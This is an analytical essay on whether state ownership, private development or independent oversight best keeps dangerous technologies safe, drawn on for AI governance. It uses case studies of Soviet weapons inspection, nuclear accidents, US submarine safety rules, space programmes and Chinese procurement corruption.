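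Employees may know of a fault before it kills anyone. An engineer's objection to a product they think is dangerous has some force if a competitor would hire them. The engineer can also leave and speak publicly. Specialists in Stalin's prison design bureaus could do neither, and a single national AI project with strict secrecy would leave its researchers with no rival employer at home and might make it a crime to talk. Private firms can still sack people who complain or bind them to silence. Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* therefore calls for legal protection from retaliation for AI workers who report dangers to the government. Resignation can also do harm, because an engineer who leaves a careful lab may take its knowledge to a less careful one.

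Finally, a government that owns a company has a stake in its success, and the government's other aims can interfere with safety. The Trump administration holds a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, and Thierer reports in his R Street Institute essay that it used the share to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. A government could keep an unsafe plant open in the same way to save jobs, while a regulator with no stake in the plant could close it without hurting the government's own business. But separate ownership does not guarantee a tough regulator. The government did not own Boeing, yet Sterman and Quinn quote a warning that existing arrangements did not ensure that FAA personnel were "adequately independent".

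### Whether competition rewards haste

Competition discourages some forms of carelessness but encourages others. Winter and Bullock grant that AI companies have strong reasons to avoid a catastrophe that would ruin their reputations and bring in regulation. They also think the pressure to move quickly can lead companies to spend too little on safety, as the race model of Armstrong and colleagues predicts. Liability does not fully correct this, because some actions that add to the pressure are too far removed from the harm. LawAI gives the example of a developer that publishes details of its model, helping slower labs catch up, which pushes the leaders to hurry. No court could sensibly hold that developer liable for what followed.

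Defenders of private development can reply that a firm gains from haste by getting ahead of its rivals. If the law requires every firm to test for three months, none gains by skipping the tests, and firms can still compete on price and quality. Compulsory insurance and Gan's common limit on computing power work in a similar way.

Supporters of free markets disagree about how far such rules should go. Thierer lists review procedures, licences and compliance mandates among the evils that nationalisation would bring, and a compulsory testing period would probably need all three. He recommends the Knight First Amendment Institute's essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, which argues for making society more resilient to attacks and failures instead of restricting what companies may release. The essay also acknowledges that governments have been reluctant to pay for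 this resilience.

National rules do not bind foreign firms. In the R Street Institute's *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, Thierer calls international pauses largely futile, because no major power will restrict itself while its adversaries advance. He accepts that treaties can help with some malicious uses of AI, as they have with nuclear and chemical weapons.

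## The case that independent oversight matters more than ownership

Supporters of state direction blame accidents on competition, and supporters of private development blame them on officials who face no consequences for failure. Others argue that independent oversight matters more than ownership. In their view, a programme becomes dangerous when the people who want it to succeed also judge whether it is safe, and ministers can judge safety as badly as shareholders.

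The two worst accidents in civil nuclear power happened at Chernobyl, a plant owned by the Soviet state, where a reactor exploded in 1986, and at Fukushima, a plant owned by the private company TEPCO, where three reactors melted down after a tsunami in 2011. In *Getting to Catastrophe*, the sociologist Charles Perrow (2012) blames bad management for both. TEPCO admitted in late 2012 that it had ignored warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis, evaded regulations and trained its workers poorly. The ministry that inspected its plants also promoted nuclear power.

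### Accidents that nobody could foresee

Perrow took up the subject after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. In *Normal Accidents*, he describes two properties that together make a system prone to disaster. In a complex system, the parts affect one another in ways that the designers did not foresee and the operators do not understand. In a tightly coupled system, processes run fast and in a fixed order, so one failure sets off the next before anyone can step in. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so the cause of a failure is usually plain. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so if a lecturer falls ill, somebody else can take the class. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled.

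Four things went wrong at Three Mile Island. Three had happened before, and the fourth was the failure of a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any one alone. Together the faults produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading, and the operators made matters worse by following their training. More than half the core melted. All of it might have melted if someone who arrived about two hours into the accident had not recognized what was happening.

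Perrow calls accidents caused by combinations of small faults "normal" because they come with the design, even though they are rare. A change of owner would not remove them, since a ministry running the same reactor would face the same interactions. Fast processes need a central command that can react at once, while puzzling faults need operators who are free to improvise, and Perrow doubts that one organisation can manage both, whoever owns it. He thinks society should redesign, scale back or abandon technologies that could kill hundreds of people in a single accident.

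### Organisations that rarely fail

Other researchers, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, found this too pessimistic. They studied organisations that had done dangerous work for years with very few accidents, such as American aircraft carriers and air traffic control. *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists the traits they thought these organisations shared. Their leaders put safety first, their staff train constantly and learn from near misses, and the people closest to a danger can act on it. They also rely on redundancy, meaning spare equipment and people who duplicate each other's checks. On a carrier, at least three people control the setting of the gear that stops a landing aircraft, and the most junior sailor can call off a landing.

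Oversight works only if bad news reaches the people in charge. Managers in a reliable organisation look for weak signals of trouble, such as a pump that keeps breaking down, and listen to the staff who report them. An organisation that discourages such reports runs a high risk of catastrophe, whether a ministry or a company owns it.

Both theories have serious weaknesses. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, point out that Perrow classified aircraft among the most accident-prone systems and mining among the less risky ones, although airliners have a very low accident rate and mines have a terrible safety record. Perrow conceded that he might have judged some systems complex because they had accidents. The high-reliability researchers chose organisations with good safety records and then attributed those records to the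 organisations' habits. Most of these organisations also had unusually little reason to cut corners. A peacetime carrier can cancel flights in bad weather, and air traffic control exists to keep aircraft apart, whereas a chemical company has to sell chemicals to stay in business.

Leveson and colleagues also warn against treating a reliable machine as a safe one. Engineers calculated that reactors of the Chernobyl design would run an average of 10,000 years between failures. NASA's Mars Polar Lander crashed although every part worked as specified, because its software registered a normal vibration in the landing legs as touchdown and shut off the engines. A weapon's low failure rate may therefore be weak evidence that it is safe for the people around it.

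### Sagan's test on American nuclear weapons

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using declassified archives on American nuclear weapons. The arsenal had never had an accidental nuclear detonation, which appeared to support the high-reliability school. But either theory could explain that record, so Sagan examined the close calls.

He found several in the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 alone. The air force fired a test missile from Vandenberg base in California, which Soviet observers could have mistaken for an attack. The staff at a silo in Montana gave themselves the ability to launch missiles independently, according to *Third Operational Requirement of Deterrence*, a set of lecture slides.

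Sagan also devoted a chapter to a 1968 accident that involved a safety measure. The air force kept a bomber circling near its early-warning radar at Thule, in Greenland, so that if the radar went silent the crew could report whether the base was under attack. The bomber crashed on the sea ice a few miles away with four hydrogen bombs aboard. If it had hit the radar, the United States would have lost both the radar and its backup, and the loss would have looked like an attack.

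Sagan concluded that normal accident theory explained this record better. As Perrow summarises the findings, training was often ineffective, and the organisations frequently failed to learn from accidents or drew counterproductive lessons from them. Safety came second to the interests of particular units, pressure to perform and "macho" values. Perrow is not a neutral judge, because normal accident theory is his own. Leveson and colleagues think the same near misses could show either how lucky the Americans were or how well their defences worked.

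The US nuclear arsenal was a state-directed programme in a market economy. The government owned the weapons and classified the accidents, and the air force, which had to keep the bombers ready, also helped judge whether the weapons were safe. *On the Brink*, Sagan's review of Eric Schlosser's history of nuclear weapons accidents, describes how engineers at Sandia, a government weapons laboratory that was part of the programme but did not have to fly the missions, won safer designs against air force opposition.

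### What an outside inspector can and cannot do

The case for independent inspectors rests on Perrow's point that preventable failures are far more common than system accidents. He blames these failures partly on pressure to produce and partly on investigators with something to protect, who tend to blame the operators because retraining a few people is easier than overhauling the plant. Neither normal accident theory nor high-reliability research leads directly to independent oversight, since inspectors cannot predict the unexpected combinations of faults that cause system accidents, and the high-reliability researchers focused mostly on habits inside an organisation.

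Government agencies also face pressure to produce. NASA has no shareholders, but before the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, it gave shuttle staff screensavers that counted down the seconds to the deadline for completing the International Space Station. Its managers meanwhile insisted that safety came first. An inspector from a separate body would not have had to meet that deadline.

Rushing may not save much time. When Leveson and colleagues simulated NASA's plans to return to the Moon, trying to speed up development shortened the schedule by less than 2 percent because hurried work had to be redone. It also made the design much less safe. Emphasising safety early improved both the schedule and the budget. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, every precaution slows a team down. If AI development resembles NASA's, the conflict between safety and speed is smaller than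 that model implies, though one simulation of one agency is weak evidence.

Inspectors also fail. Shortly before a toxic leak at a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia in 1985, federal safety inspectors declared the plant very safe. After the leak, they called the plant an accident waiting to happen and fined the company. Insurers could do the inspecting instead, but they can lose interest in it. Perrow describes a large reinsurer that made more money by trading the currencies its premiums came in than by avoiding claims, so it hired more traders and cut its property inspectors. *Why do regulatory organizations fail?* (2019) summarises his view that regulators fail when their chiefs have interests at odds with safety or when powerful companies can influence the rules.

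Perrow also thinks ownership matters to some extent. He partly blames privatisation and deregulation for the growing pressure to produce. He notes that petrochemical companies have handed some of their riskiest maintenance to contractors with poorly trained workers, whose deaths do not appear in the industry's safety statistics. Strong inspectors could correct some of the resulting problems, but they would have more of them to deal with.

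### Rivalry and secrecy

Soviet and American commanders each had reason to take risks because of the other side. *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* quotes Sagan's account of a problem that the political scientist Peter Feaver named. Political leaders demanded that American forces always be able to destroy a huge range of Soviet targets at a moment's notice, and that no weapon ever go off by accident or without authority. Measures that serve the first demand, such as keeping armed bombers in the air, make the second harder to meet.

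Rivalry can also weaken the inspectors. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that the Trump administration publicly resisted anything like "an FDA for AI", a regulator modelled on the agency that approves medicines, because it did not want to slow American companies in the race against China. Fears about cyberattacks still led officials to improvise regulation twice in one summer.

Secrecy shuts out people who might contradict an optimistic operator. Sagan needed once-secret files to find close calls that had happened decades earlier in a democracy with a free press. An observer could have predicted that these incidents would stay hidden by asking who could see the records, but not by asking whether the system was state-directed or market-driven.

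### Wheeler's case against AI self-regulation

Most frontier AI companies still largely judge their own models. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, argues in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* (2026) that the companies' decisions need to serve the public interest and that the companies' own rules will not ensure that they do.

He and Bill Baer, a former head of antitrust enforcement, set out the reasoning in Brookings' *The empty national AI policy framework* (2026). They argue that a handful of executives, who answer mainly to themselves and their shareholders, decide how AI models behave and who may use them. "Power does not regulate itself," they write, and they want an expert federal agency with enforceable rules, like those the United States created for railways and atomic power. They worry mainly about concentrated power,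 which they consider a more immediate danger than machines escaping control. Their argument applies to catastrophic accidents only if the same executives would also misjudge the risk of those accidents.

The history of US nuclear power complicates the case for independent oversight. For two decades the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and licensed reactors, until Congress split it in 1974. The separate regulator did not quickly change how companies ran their plants, and four years after it opened, a reactor at Three Mile Island partially melted down.

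The White House accord that AI developers signed in September 2026 has drawn the same objection. Wheeler complained in Brookings' *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that it lets companies define their own oversight. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) called for binding enforcement or federal oversight to back it. Former Federal Trade Commission chair Lina Khan called self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure", according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026).

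Leading AI companies accept part of this case. Axios reports that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all want outsiders to test frontier models before release. OpenAI's Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, asks Congress for mandatory national safety requirements. Google's Walker (2026), in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, prefers an industry-backed body under federal supervision that would set standards and verify voluntary audits. Because the audits would be voluntary, a developer could decline one it expected to fail. An article in Lawfare notes that the existing industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, has no legal authority, compulsory membership or government oversight.

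### Inspectors where one party rules

An inspector with a separate office is independent only if she can also report a fault without losing her job, get a court to enforce her order against someone powerful, and reach the public if her superiors ignore her. Where one party appoints the regulators and judges and controls the press, all of these protections depend on the same people, who may badly want the programme she inspects to go ahead.

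Some separation between inspectors and producers is still possible in a one-party state. The Soviet army officers stationed in arms factories did not answer to the factory directors, and they wanted guns that worked. A one-party government can use such inspectors to find faults it wants to fix. Inspectors know that it has much less use for a finding that the leader's favourite programme should stop.

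China's AI regulators have plenty of power over companies but have not used it to make safety testing public. Concordia, an AI safety organisation, found that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety evaluation results with any release over the past year, according to the columnist Catherine Thorbecke.

Oversight can be independent of ownership only in some countries. In a democracy, a separate agency can inspect a state-owned producer. In a one-party state, the government directs both the producer and the inspector, and selling the factory to private investors would not change that. Part of the dispute over state and private development is therefore about whether anyone can safely contradict the government. Defenders of private development can add that companies with their own money and lawyers help to sustain such opposition. A nationalised American lab would still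 face Congress and the courts, but a government that owned the lab, used it to race China and classified its work would recreate much of the arrangement that Sagan studied.

### Where the three positions disagree

The positions lead to different expectations about four matters of fact.

| Question | State direction is safer | Private development is safer | Oversight matters more |
|---|---|---|---|
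| Reliability: whose machines fail less? | State programmes, with no domestic rivals to hurry them | Private makers, who pay for failures | Programmes whose inspectors have no stake in them |
| Reporting: who discloses accidents? | Governments that can order every operator to report | Firms that face lawsuits, rivals and journalists | Operators whose records outsiders can demand |
| Halting: who stops a dangerous programme? | Governments, by decree | Investors and customers, by leaving | Authorities that gain nothing from continuing |
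| Verifiability: whose restraint can outsiders check? | Governments that control every developer at home | Countries where staff and reporters can talk | Countries that already have independent inspectors |

The effect of ownership on reliability is easiest to test where public and private operators work under the same inspectors, as in statistical studies that compare their safety violations. No such direct comparison exists for weapons, though the American navy's submarine safety programme is a useful example of a state body with strict internal checks. Classified American programmes offer the best test of what affects accident reporting. If they concealed accidents about as often as Soviet programmes did, secrecy matters more than the economic system.

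The useful cases for studying halts are those in which someone gave up a working technology because it was dangerous, while a rival still had it. Whether a halt can be verified depends on what a foreign inspector could see, and a government able to stop every lab in the country overnight might also be able to hide a lab it had left running.

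## How reliable the weapons and machines were

Stalin's arms factories cut corners even though they had no domestic competitors or shareholders, which suggests that competition is not the main reason for bad workmanship. They did so because the plan gave each factory a quantity to deliver, and managers lost their bonuses if they fell short.

### How the Soviet army got guns that worked

Harrison and Markevich argue in *The Soviet Market for Weapons* that the quality of guns was harder to enforce than the number, which anyone could count. An officer might see at once that a gun was shoddy, but proving it to an arbitrator took time, and the factory might treat him worse the next year. Once the plan had fixed numbers and prices, the safest way for a factory to save effort was therefore to deliver the right number of worse guns.

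Suppose the army has 100,000 rubles to spend on guns. A good gun costs 1,000 rubles to make and is worth 1,000 to the army. A poor one that looks the same costs 500 to make and is worth only 250, so the army signs a contract for 100 good guns. The factory then substitutes poor guns for some of the good ones. Each swap saves the factory 500 rubles and costs the army 750. Finding another supplier would cost the army 45,000 rubles, so it will accept any loss up to that amount. The factory can therefore swap up to 45,000 / 750 = 60 guns. If it does, the army pays in full and receives 40 good guns and 60 poor ones.

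The factory has gained 30,000 rubles and the army has lost 45,000. The other 15,000 is waste, because the factory spent more on the poor guns than they are worth to anyone. Both sides could do better if the factory made fewer guns and made them all well:

| Delivery | Cost to the factory (rubles) | Value to the army (rubles) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 good guns, as agreed | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 40 good and 60 poor | 70,000 | 55,000 |
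| 70 good | 70,000 | 70,000 |
| 55 good | 55,000 | 55,000 |

Compared with the mixed delivery, delivering 70 good guns costs the factory nothing extra and leaves the army 15,000 rubles better off. Delivering 55 means the factory gains the 15,000 rubles instead. Any number in between leaves both better off. But an auditor can easily spot 60 guns delivered against a contract for 100, so the factory will agree only if the army promises not to report the shortfall.

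Each factory had its own quality department, whose head worked for the factory director. *Quality, experience, and monopoly* (Markevich and Harrison, 2006) describes one department head who refused to pass defective goods without a written order. The director gave way, but sacked him two months later. Another tried to cable the ministry about the pressure on him, but his director stopped the cable. Appealing to the ministry seldom helped, because ministers had their own plans to fulfil and cared about quantity afterwards, despite their earlier speeches about quality.

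This was why the army kept its own officers in the plants. *Voenpriemka* (Harrison and Simonov, 2000) dates the system of military representatives to a statute of February 1930. By 1940 there were 20,281 of them, including civilian staff, up from two or three thousand in 1938. Harrison and Simonov guess that a typical plant had a team of 30 to 50. The representatives could enter any part of the factory at any hour, read its technical documents, refuse its goods and, if necessary, stop production. The defence ministry paid them, and the rules forbade them to accept anything from the factory. At one plant in 1947 the officers earned up to 2,000 rubles a month, while the factory's own quality staff averaged 400.

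The military representatives' main power was to refuse goods. In the first two months of 1934 the Tula gun factory made 3,000 carbines and had to present them for acceptance 23,000 times, nearly eight times each on average. The army took only 800 rifles and none of the 106 machine guns. At a munitions factory in 1940, the plant's own inspectors scrapped 2.74 percent of 6.6 million shell cases, and the military representative then scrapped another 10.5 percent. At two armament factories in 1946 and 1947 the army rejected more than 40 percent of the output.

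Such figures might suggest that inspection was failing, since the factories never learned to get it right the first time. Markevich and Harrison explain with a small model why rejections would continue even if inspection worked. Each year the army expects slightly better goods than it got the year before, by an amount γ. It rejects a share equal to β times the gap between what it expected and what it received. The factory would prefer to make goods of some minimum quality m, but it raises quality above m by α times the share that the army rejected the previous year. Once quality settles down, the gap is always γ, so the share rejected is r = βγ and the quality is

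q = m + αβγ.

With m = 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, α = 0.8, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.2, the army rejects 10 percent of the goods every year and quality settles at 0.58. If the army doubles γ, quality rises to 0.66, but it must reject 20 percent, so it gets better guns only by accepting fewer of them.

During the war the Soviet army could not do without tanks, so it accepted many with defects. At one large factory, only 7 percent of the tanks accepted in 1942 were free of defects, though the figure rose to 49 percent by 1945. Across the industry in July 1943, the army's representatives eventually accepted 99 percent of the tanks offered to them. Technical faults accounted for 12 percent of all Soviet tank losses in the war. One senior officer remembered a battle on the Stalingrad front in which only about 100 of 400 tanks took part.

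The army and the factories ended their struggle with the sort of bargain that the gun example suggests. Military representatives were strict about quality but lax about dates. Factories routinely reported next month's output as this month's, and the army kept quiet. In 1944 a military representative and a factory director both signed a cable they knew was false, claiming that the plant had fulfilled 101.5 percent of its April programme. Military representatives had reported only two of the cases like this that party auditors uncovered.

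The pricing rules worked against the inspectors because a factory might gain by making faulty goods. Harrison and Simonov describe a 1937 complaint by the finance minister that factories often received a final price based on what they had spent, including the cost of botched work. Factories could also sell the rejects to other buyers, sometimes to the army itself for training.

The auditors mostly wrote about plants where something had gone wrong, so nobody can calculate from their files how often the average Soviet weapon failed. The T-34 tank and the Il-2 attack aircraft were rugged enough to help win the war. Military representatives checked goods mainly against the approved design, which could not reveal a flaw in the design itself, such as the one in the Chernobyl reactor. Still, the archives suggest that quality improved when a buyer that would suffer from bad guns put its own inspectors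 in the plant, and fell when that buyer became desperate.

### American software that its users saw too late

The Pentagon, like the Soviet army, often struggles to get what it needs from a handful of suppliers. In *Machine Failing*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding studies how this affects software. The armed forces usually outsource it and follow a waterfall model, in which officials write the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the system, and its future operators do not test it until near the end. By then, changing the basic design costs too much.

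Ding thinks late feedback causes accidents because it leads contractors to build confusing controls, miss dangers that any operator would have pointed out, and leave known faults in place rather than start again. An army psychologist recalled an early control panel for the Patriot air defence system that was so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The army issued the panel to soldiers anyway because it had already spent the money.

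Ding's opening example is also about the Patriot. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot battery defending the area had failed to engage it. Its computer counted time in tenths of a second, which binary arithmetic can store only approximately. Each count was wrong by about a ten-millionth of a second, and after the computer had run continuously for 100 hours, its clock was off by about a third of a second. A Scud travels more than 500 metres in that time, so the system looked for it in the wrong part of the sky. Technicians knew about the error and had written a correction, but they had not rushed it to the troops because they did not expect anyone to run the computer that long without a restart.

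In August 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned into the path of an oil tanker near the Strait of Malacca, and ten sailors died in the collision. Touch screens had replaced the ship's mechanical throttles. The captain was running the steering system in a backup mode that removed some safeguards and let several stations take control, and the crew lost track of which one was steering. The navy had not consulted its own human-factors specialists when it modernised the system. In a later navy survey, crews "overwhelmingly" preferred mechanical controls.

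The navy dismissed the McCain's top officers, but nobody held the people who had bought and designed the system accountable. Ding found a similar pattern after the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. The crew had reported that the airliner was descending when it was climbing. The official report refers to the captain more than 70 times in its 153 pages. It never mentions RCA, the company that built the ship's combat system, although one of RCA's engineers had fought for a display showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

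Ding traces each accident back through the decisions that led to it, using declassified documents, interviews and an archive of discussions among computer specialists. He then checks whether his theory explains the evidence better than Perrow's normal accidents theory or the high-reliability research does. He deliberately chose three accidents that other writers had treated as typical of those two theories: the Vincennes, the McCain and a series of incidents in 2003 in which Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft. His fourth case is a success, the software that the US Air Force used to schedule flights out of Kabul in 2021. Air force programmers had built it through constant trials with users, and they fixed it within 12 hours when the number of flights overwhelmed it.

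That success lasted 17 days, and a failure would have forced some planes to land in the wrong place, which is much less dangerous than firing at an airliner. The accidents also had other causes. Investigators found that the McCain's crew was acutely fatigued and poorly trained on the new system. More importantly, Ding studied only American cases, because he could get interviews and records in the United States, and he chose particular cases instead of counting all failures. His work therefore cannot show whether American military software fails more or less often than Soviet or Chinese software.

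His findings don't support a simple claim that either private or state ownership makes systems more reliable. Private contractors built the systems that failed, but they followed a government standard that discouraged designers and users from working together. A government team built the system that worked, using methods that commercial software firms had made common. With both the Soviet representatives and the Kabul programmers, someone who would bear the consequences of a fault had a say before the army accepted the product.

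### The Thresher and the SUBSAFE rules

Submarines allow a more direct comparison, because the superpowers each built more than 200 nuclear-powered ones and a sinking is harder to hide than a faulty tank.

The American submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive on 10 April 1963 with 129 people aboard. *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003) gave Congress the navy's best reconstruction of the sinking. The Thresher had about 3,000 silver-brazed pipe joints that had to withstand the pressure of the sea. During her last refit, the yard tested 145 of them, on the condition that testing did not delay the ship. Fourteen percent were below standard, and at that rate more than 400 of the 3,000 would have been bad. The navy thinks at least one joint gave way and flooded the engine room. Spray short-circuited the electrical equipment, the reactor shut down, and the submarine lost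 propulsion. The crew tried to blow water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but moisture in the air pipes probably froze and blocked them.

Some specialists disagree about the flooding. USS Virginia Base's *Information and Security Issues Associated with the Loss of the USS THRESHER* argues that a leak at that depth would have filled the compartment with noise and fog, and that the crew would not have reported only "minor difficulties". Either way, the inspection had stopped when it threatened the schedule. The navy owned the yard that built and refitted the Thresher, so a profit motive cannot explain why the inspection stopped.

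Two months later the navy set up SUBSAFE, a programme solely to keep water out of submarines and to get them back to the surface if it enters. Its rules cover the design, materials, construction and testing of every part that either task depends on. Workers must sign a record of each job, and the navy keeps the records for the life of the submarine. The programme does not accept a weld without a record, even if the weld is good. Anyone who opens a certified system for repair must document the work and restore the system to its certified condition.

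Before a submarine goes to sea, the manager responsible for its cost and schedule must present evidence that it is safe to a senior official. An engineer from a separate technical office and a representative of the safety office attend, and either can stop the process until someone resolves their concern. The navy also stations a supervising authority at each contractor and audits private yards, its own yards and its headquarters.

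Sullivan counted sixteen American submarines lost outside combat between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years. Since then the navy has lost one, USS Scorpion, which sank in May 1968 with 99 men aboard and did not have SUBSAFE certification. *USS Thresher* (2023), published by NAVSEA, the navy command that runs SUBSAFE, gives the same totals.

The navy is judging its own programme here, and the comparison somewhat overstates SUBSAFE's effect. Most of the sixteen sank before 1946, when submarines were cruder, so losses would probably have fallen even without SUBSAFE. Cox (2018), the navy's chief historian, points out in *U.S. Navy Non-Combat Submarine Losses and Major Accidents* that the totals also depend on choices such as whether to include submarines that sank before entering service or that the navy later raised. Sullivan said that SUBSAFE would not have saved the Scorpion, but the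 U.S. Naval Institute notes that the court of inquiry could not determine why she sank. An article reprinted in the Congressional Record (1999) describes leaking valves that had restricted her to a depth of 300 feet. Even so, the navy has not lost a certified submarine in more than sixty years, which is a strong record.

A review in the mid-1980s found that past success had made people complacent and that some had begun to treat the standards as goals rather than requirements. Test records have also been falsified. For about three decades, a metallurgist at a private foundry in Washington state faked the results of strength tests on steel castings for navy submarines. The company, Bradken, paid $10.9 million in 2020 to settle the case. No submarine is known to have failed because of the steel, but inspectors who relied on signed records missed the fraud for decades.

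### Soviet and Russian submarines

Six nuclear-powered submarines have sunk in the open sea while in service:

| Submarine | Navy | Year | Deaths | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresher | American | 1963 | 129 | Probably flooding |
| Scorpion | American | 1968 | 99 | Unknown |
| K-8 | Soviet | 1970 | 52 | Fire |
| K-219 | Soviet | 1986 | 4 | Explosion in a missile tube |
| Komsomolets | Soviet | 1989 | 42 | Fire |
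| Kursk | Russian | 2000 | 118 | Torpedo explosion |

The figures for K-8 and K-219 come from Bellona, a Norwegian environmental organisation that studies Russia's nuclear fleet, and the Kursk's from The Moscow Times' *The Deadliest Submarine Accidents in Soviet and Russian History* (2024). The table leaves out K-429, which the Soviet navy raised after it sank in a coastal bay in 1983, and K-159, a retired submarine that sank under tow in 2003. It also omits the diesel submarines K-129, which sank in 1968 with 98 men, and B-37, which blew up in harbour in 1962.

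The American and Soviet death tolls are similar, at 228 and 216, but both American losses came before SUBSAFE covered the whole fleet, and all the other losses came later. Digges (2007), writing for Bellona, found no report of a reactor accident at sea on an American naval vessel, whereas the Soviet navy had several. In 1961, a cooling system leak on the submarine K-19 nearly caused a meltdown. Counts of reactor accidents are less certain than counts of sinkings, because the Russian navy admitted only to the K-19 accident when Bellona (2003) asked.

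SUBSAFE is a state programme inside a market economy, so the market does not by itself explain the difference. The government is the only customer for American nuclear submarines. It writes the rules, pays for the extra work and decides whether a submarine may sail. Private yards build the submarines, but they need the navy's qualification to bid for work. The supervising authority at each yard does much the same job as a Soviet military representative and has the same power to refuse the product.

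Two differences seem to matter more than ownership. Soviet representatives shared responsibility for supplying the army, so rejecting a tank made that job harder. The navy's safety office has no production quota, and the manager who has a schedule to meet cannot overrule it. The navy has also never had to run SUBSAFE during a war in which it was losing submarines and needed to replace them quickly. The safety office still belongs to the command that buys the submarines, so it is not fully independent. Its record suggests that a state body can check its own work if it separates the people who want the submarine finished from the people who certify it, at least when it does not need the submarine urgently.

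The loss of the submarine Kursk complicates any explanation of the Russian record that relies on central planning. The submarine sank nearly nine years after the Soviet Union dissolved, when one of its torpedoes, fuelled by hydrogen peroxide, failed and set off an explosion. By then the Russian navy was desperately short of money, which could explain as much of the record as the way the state organised its shipyards.

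### Soyuz and the Space Shuttle

Contrary to the usual expectation, the Soviet-designed Soyuz spacecraft has a safety record at least as good as the American Space Shuttle's. The Shuttle flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011 and killed 14 astronauts in two accidents, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. Soyuz has carried crews more than 150 times since 1967 and killed four cosmonauts in two accidents, the last in 1971. Fatal accidents occurred on 1.5 percent of Shuttle flights and about 1.3 percent of Soyuz flights, but Soyuz has made more than 140 crewed flights without a death since 1971.

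Luck could account for some of this. If each flight carried the Shuttle's risk of 2 in 135, a run of 140 safe flights would happen about 12 percent of the time. The designs also differ. Soyuz is a small capsule with a rocket that can pull the crew away from a failing launcher, as it did in 1983, and the Shuttle had no such rocket. An engineer might therefore expect Soyuz to be safer whoever built it.

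NASA ran the Shuttle, and private contractors built it to government order, as they do submarines, so neither was a product of competition. Comparing NASA with the US Navy is therefore more useful than comparing Washington with Moscow, because the two agencies belonged to the same government and bought from the same kind of firms but had very different safety arrangements. According to NAVSEA, the investigators of the Columbia accident named SUBSAFE, the Navy's submarine safety programme, as one of three programmes that NASA could learn from.

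### Inspection and corruption in China

China copied the Soviet practice in the 1950s, and its military still places representatives in arms plants. Most of the military's files are closed, so outsiders cannot tell how many weapons these representatives reject or what they give up to get better ones. Public evidence about Chinese weapons procurement consists mainly of corruption cases.

The most prominent cases began with the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based nuclear missiles. In July 2023 Xi Jinping replaced its commander and its political commissar. That month, the department that buys the military's weapons asked for tips about corrupt purchases made since October 2017. Li Shangfu, who had run that department from 2017 to 2022, lost his post as defence minister in October 2023. In May 2026 the authorities announced that he and his predecessor as minister, Wei Fenghe, who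 had been the first commander of the Rocket Force, had received death sentences with a reprieve. According to Confirmado's *La Justicia de China condena a muerte a dos exministros de Defensa* (2026), the court convicted Wei of taking bribes and Li of taking and paying them.

The purge has since reached more senior officers and the defence industry regulator. CNA's *China expels generals accused of graft from Communist Party* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the party expelled Liu Zhenli and Zhang Youxia, until recently China's highest-ranking general, over cases that state media said involved "exceptionally large sums of money". Zhang Youxia had headed weapons procurement before Li. Reuters' *China sentences former defence industry regulator to 10 years for graft* (2026) describes a case closer to inspection, that of Zhang Jianhua, a former deputy head of the regulator who had also directed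 its centre for reviewing military projects. The court found that he took more than 55 million yuan, about $8 million, between 2008 and 2025 and helped people with approvals and investments in return.

None of these verdicts includes a finding that a missile failed. The strongest public claim about quality came in January 2024, when people familiar with American intelligence assessments told Bloomberg that the Rocket Force had missiles filled with water instead of fuel, and silos with lids that would not open properly. The water claim may be a misunderstanding, since "injecting water" is a Chinese expression for padding something out. China successfully fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024, but one test is little evidence of the condition of hundreds of others. Xi may also have political reasons for removing generals, and outsiders know the charges only through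 courts and news agencies that the party controls.

The corruption cases still bear on reliability because they involve the people above the inspectors. Markevich and Harrison found only one specific case of a Soviet factory director trying to bribe a military representative, in 1936, and the representative reported him. Many Soviet files remain closed, so there may have been more. The army paid its representatives well, and their chiefs wanted guns that worked. A Chinese representative who rejected a faulty component in 2018 would have been reporting to a procurement system whose head was taking bribes.

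## Which accidents were reported and which were concealed

Finding a fault protects other crews only if they learn about it. Before the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, Soviet engineers had known for more than two years about the fault that probably destroyed the reactor, and had written to the power stations about it.

### From Leningrad to Chernobyl

The fullest account is *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), also called INSAG-7. A group of safety experts wrote it for the International Atomic Energy Agency to correct their own 1986 report. INSAG-7 includes the findings of a 1991 commission that worked for the Soviet nuclear regulator.

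Chernobyl's reactors were RBMKs, a Soviet type in which water rose through a large block of graphite and cooled the uranium fuel. Water absorbs some of the neutrons that keep a chain reaction going, and steam absorbs far fewer, so when more of the water boiled, the reaction could speed up and boil still more. Operators slowed the reaction with neutron-absorbing rods. Most rods had a length of graphite hanging beneath the absorbing part, and when a rod was fully raised, 1.25 metres of water stood below the graphite. A falling rod replaced that water with graphite, which briefly sped up the reaction at the bottom of the core. The rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in.

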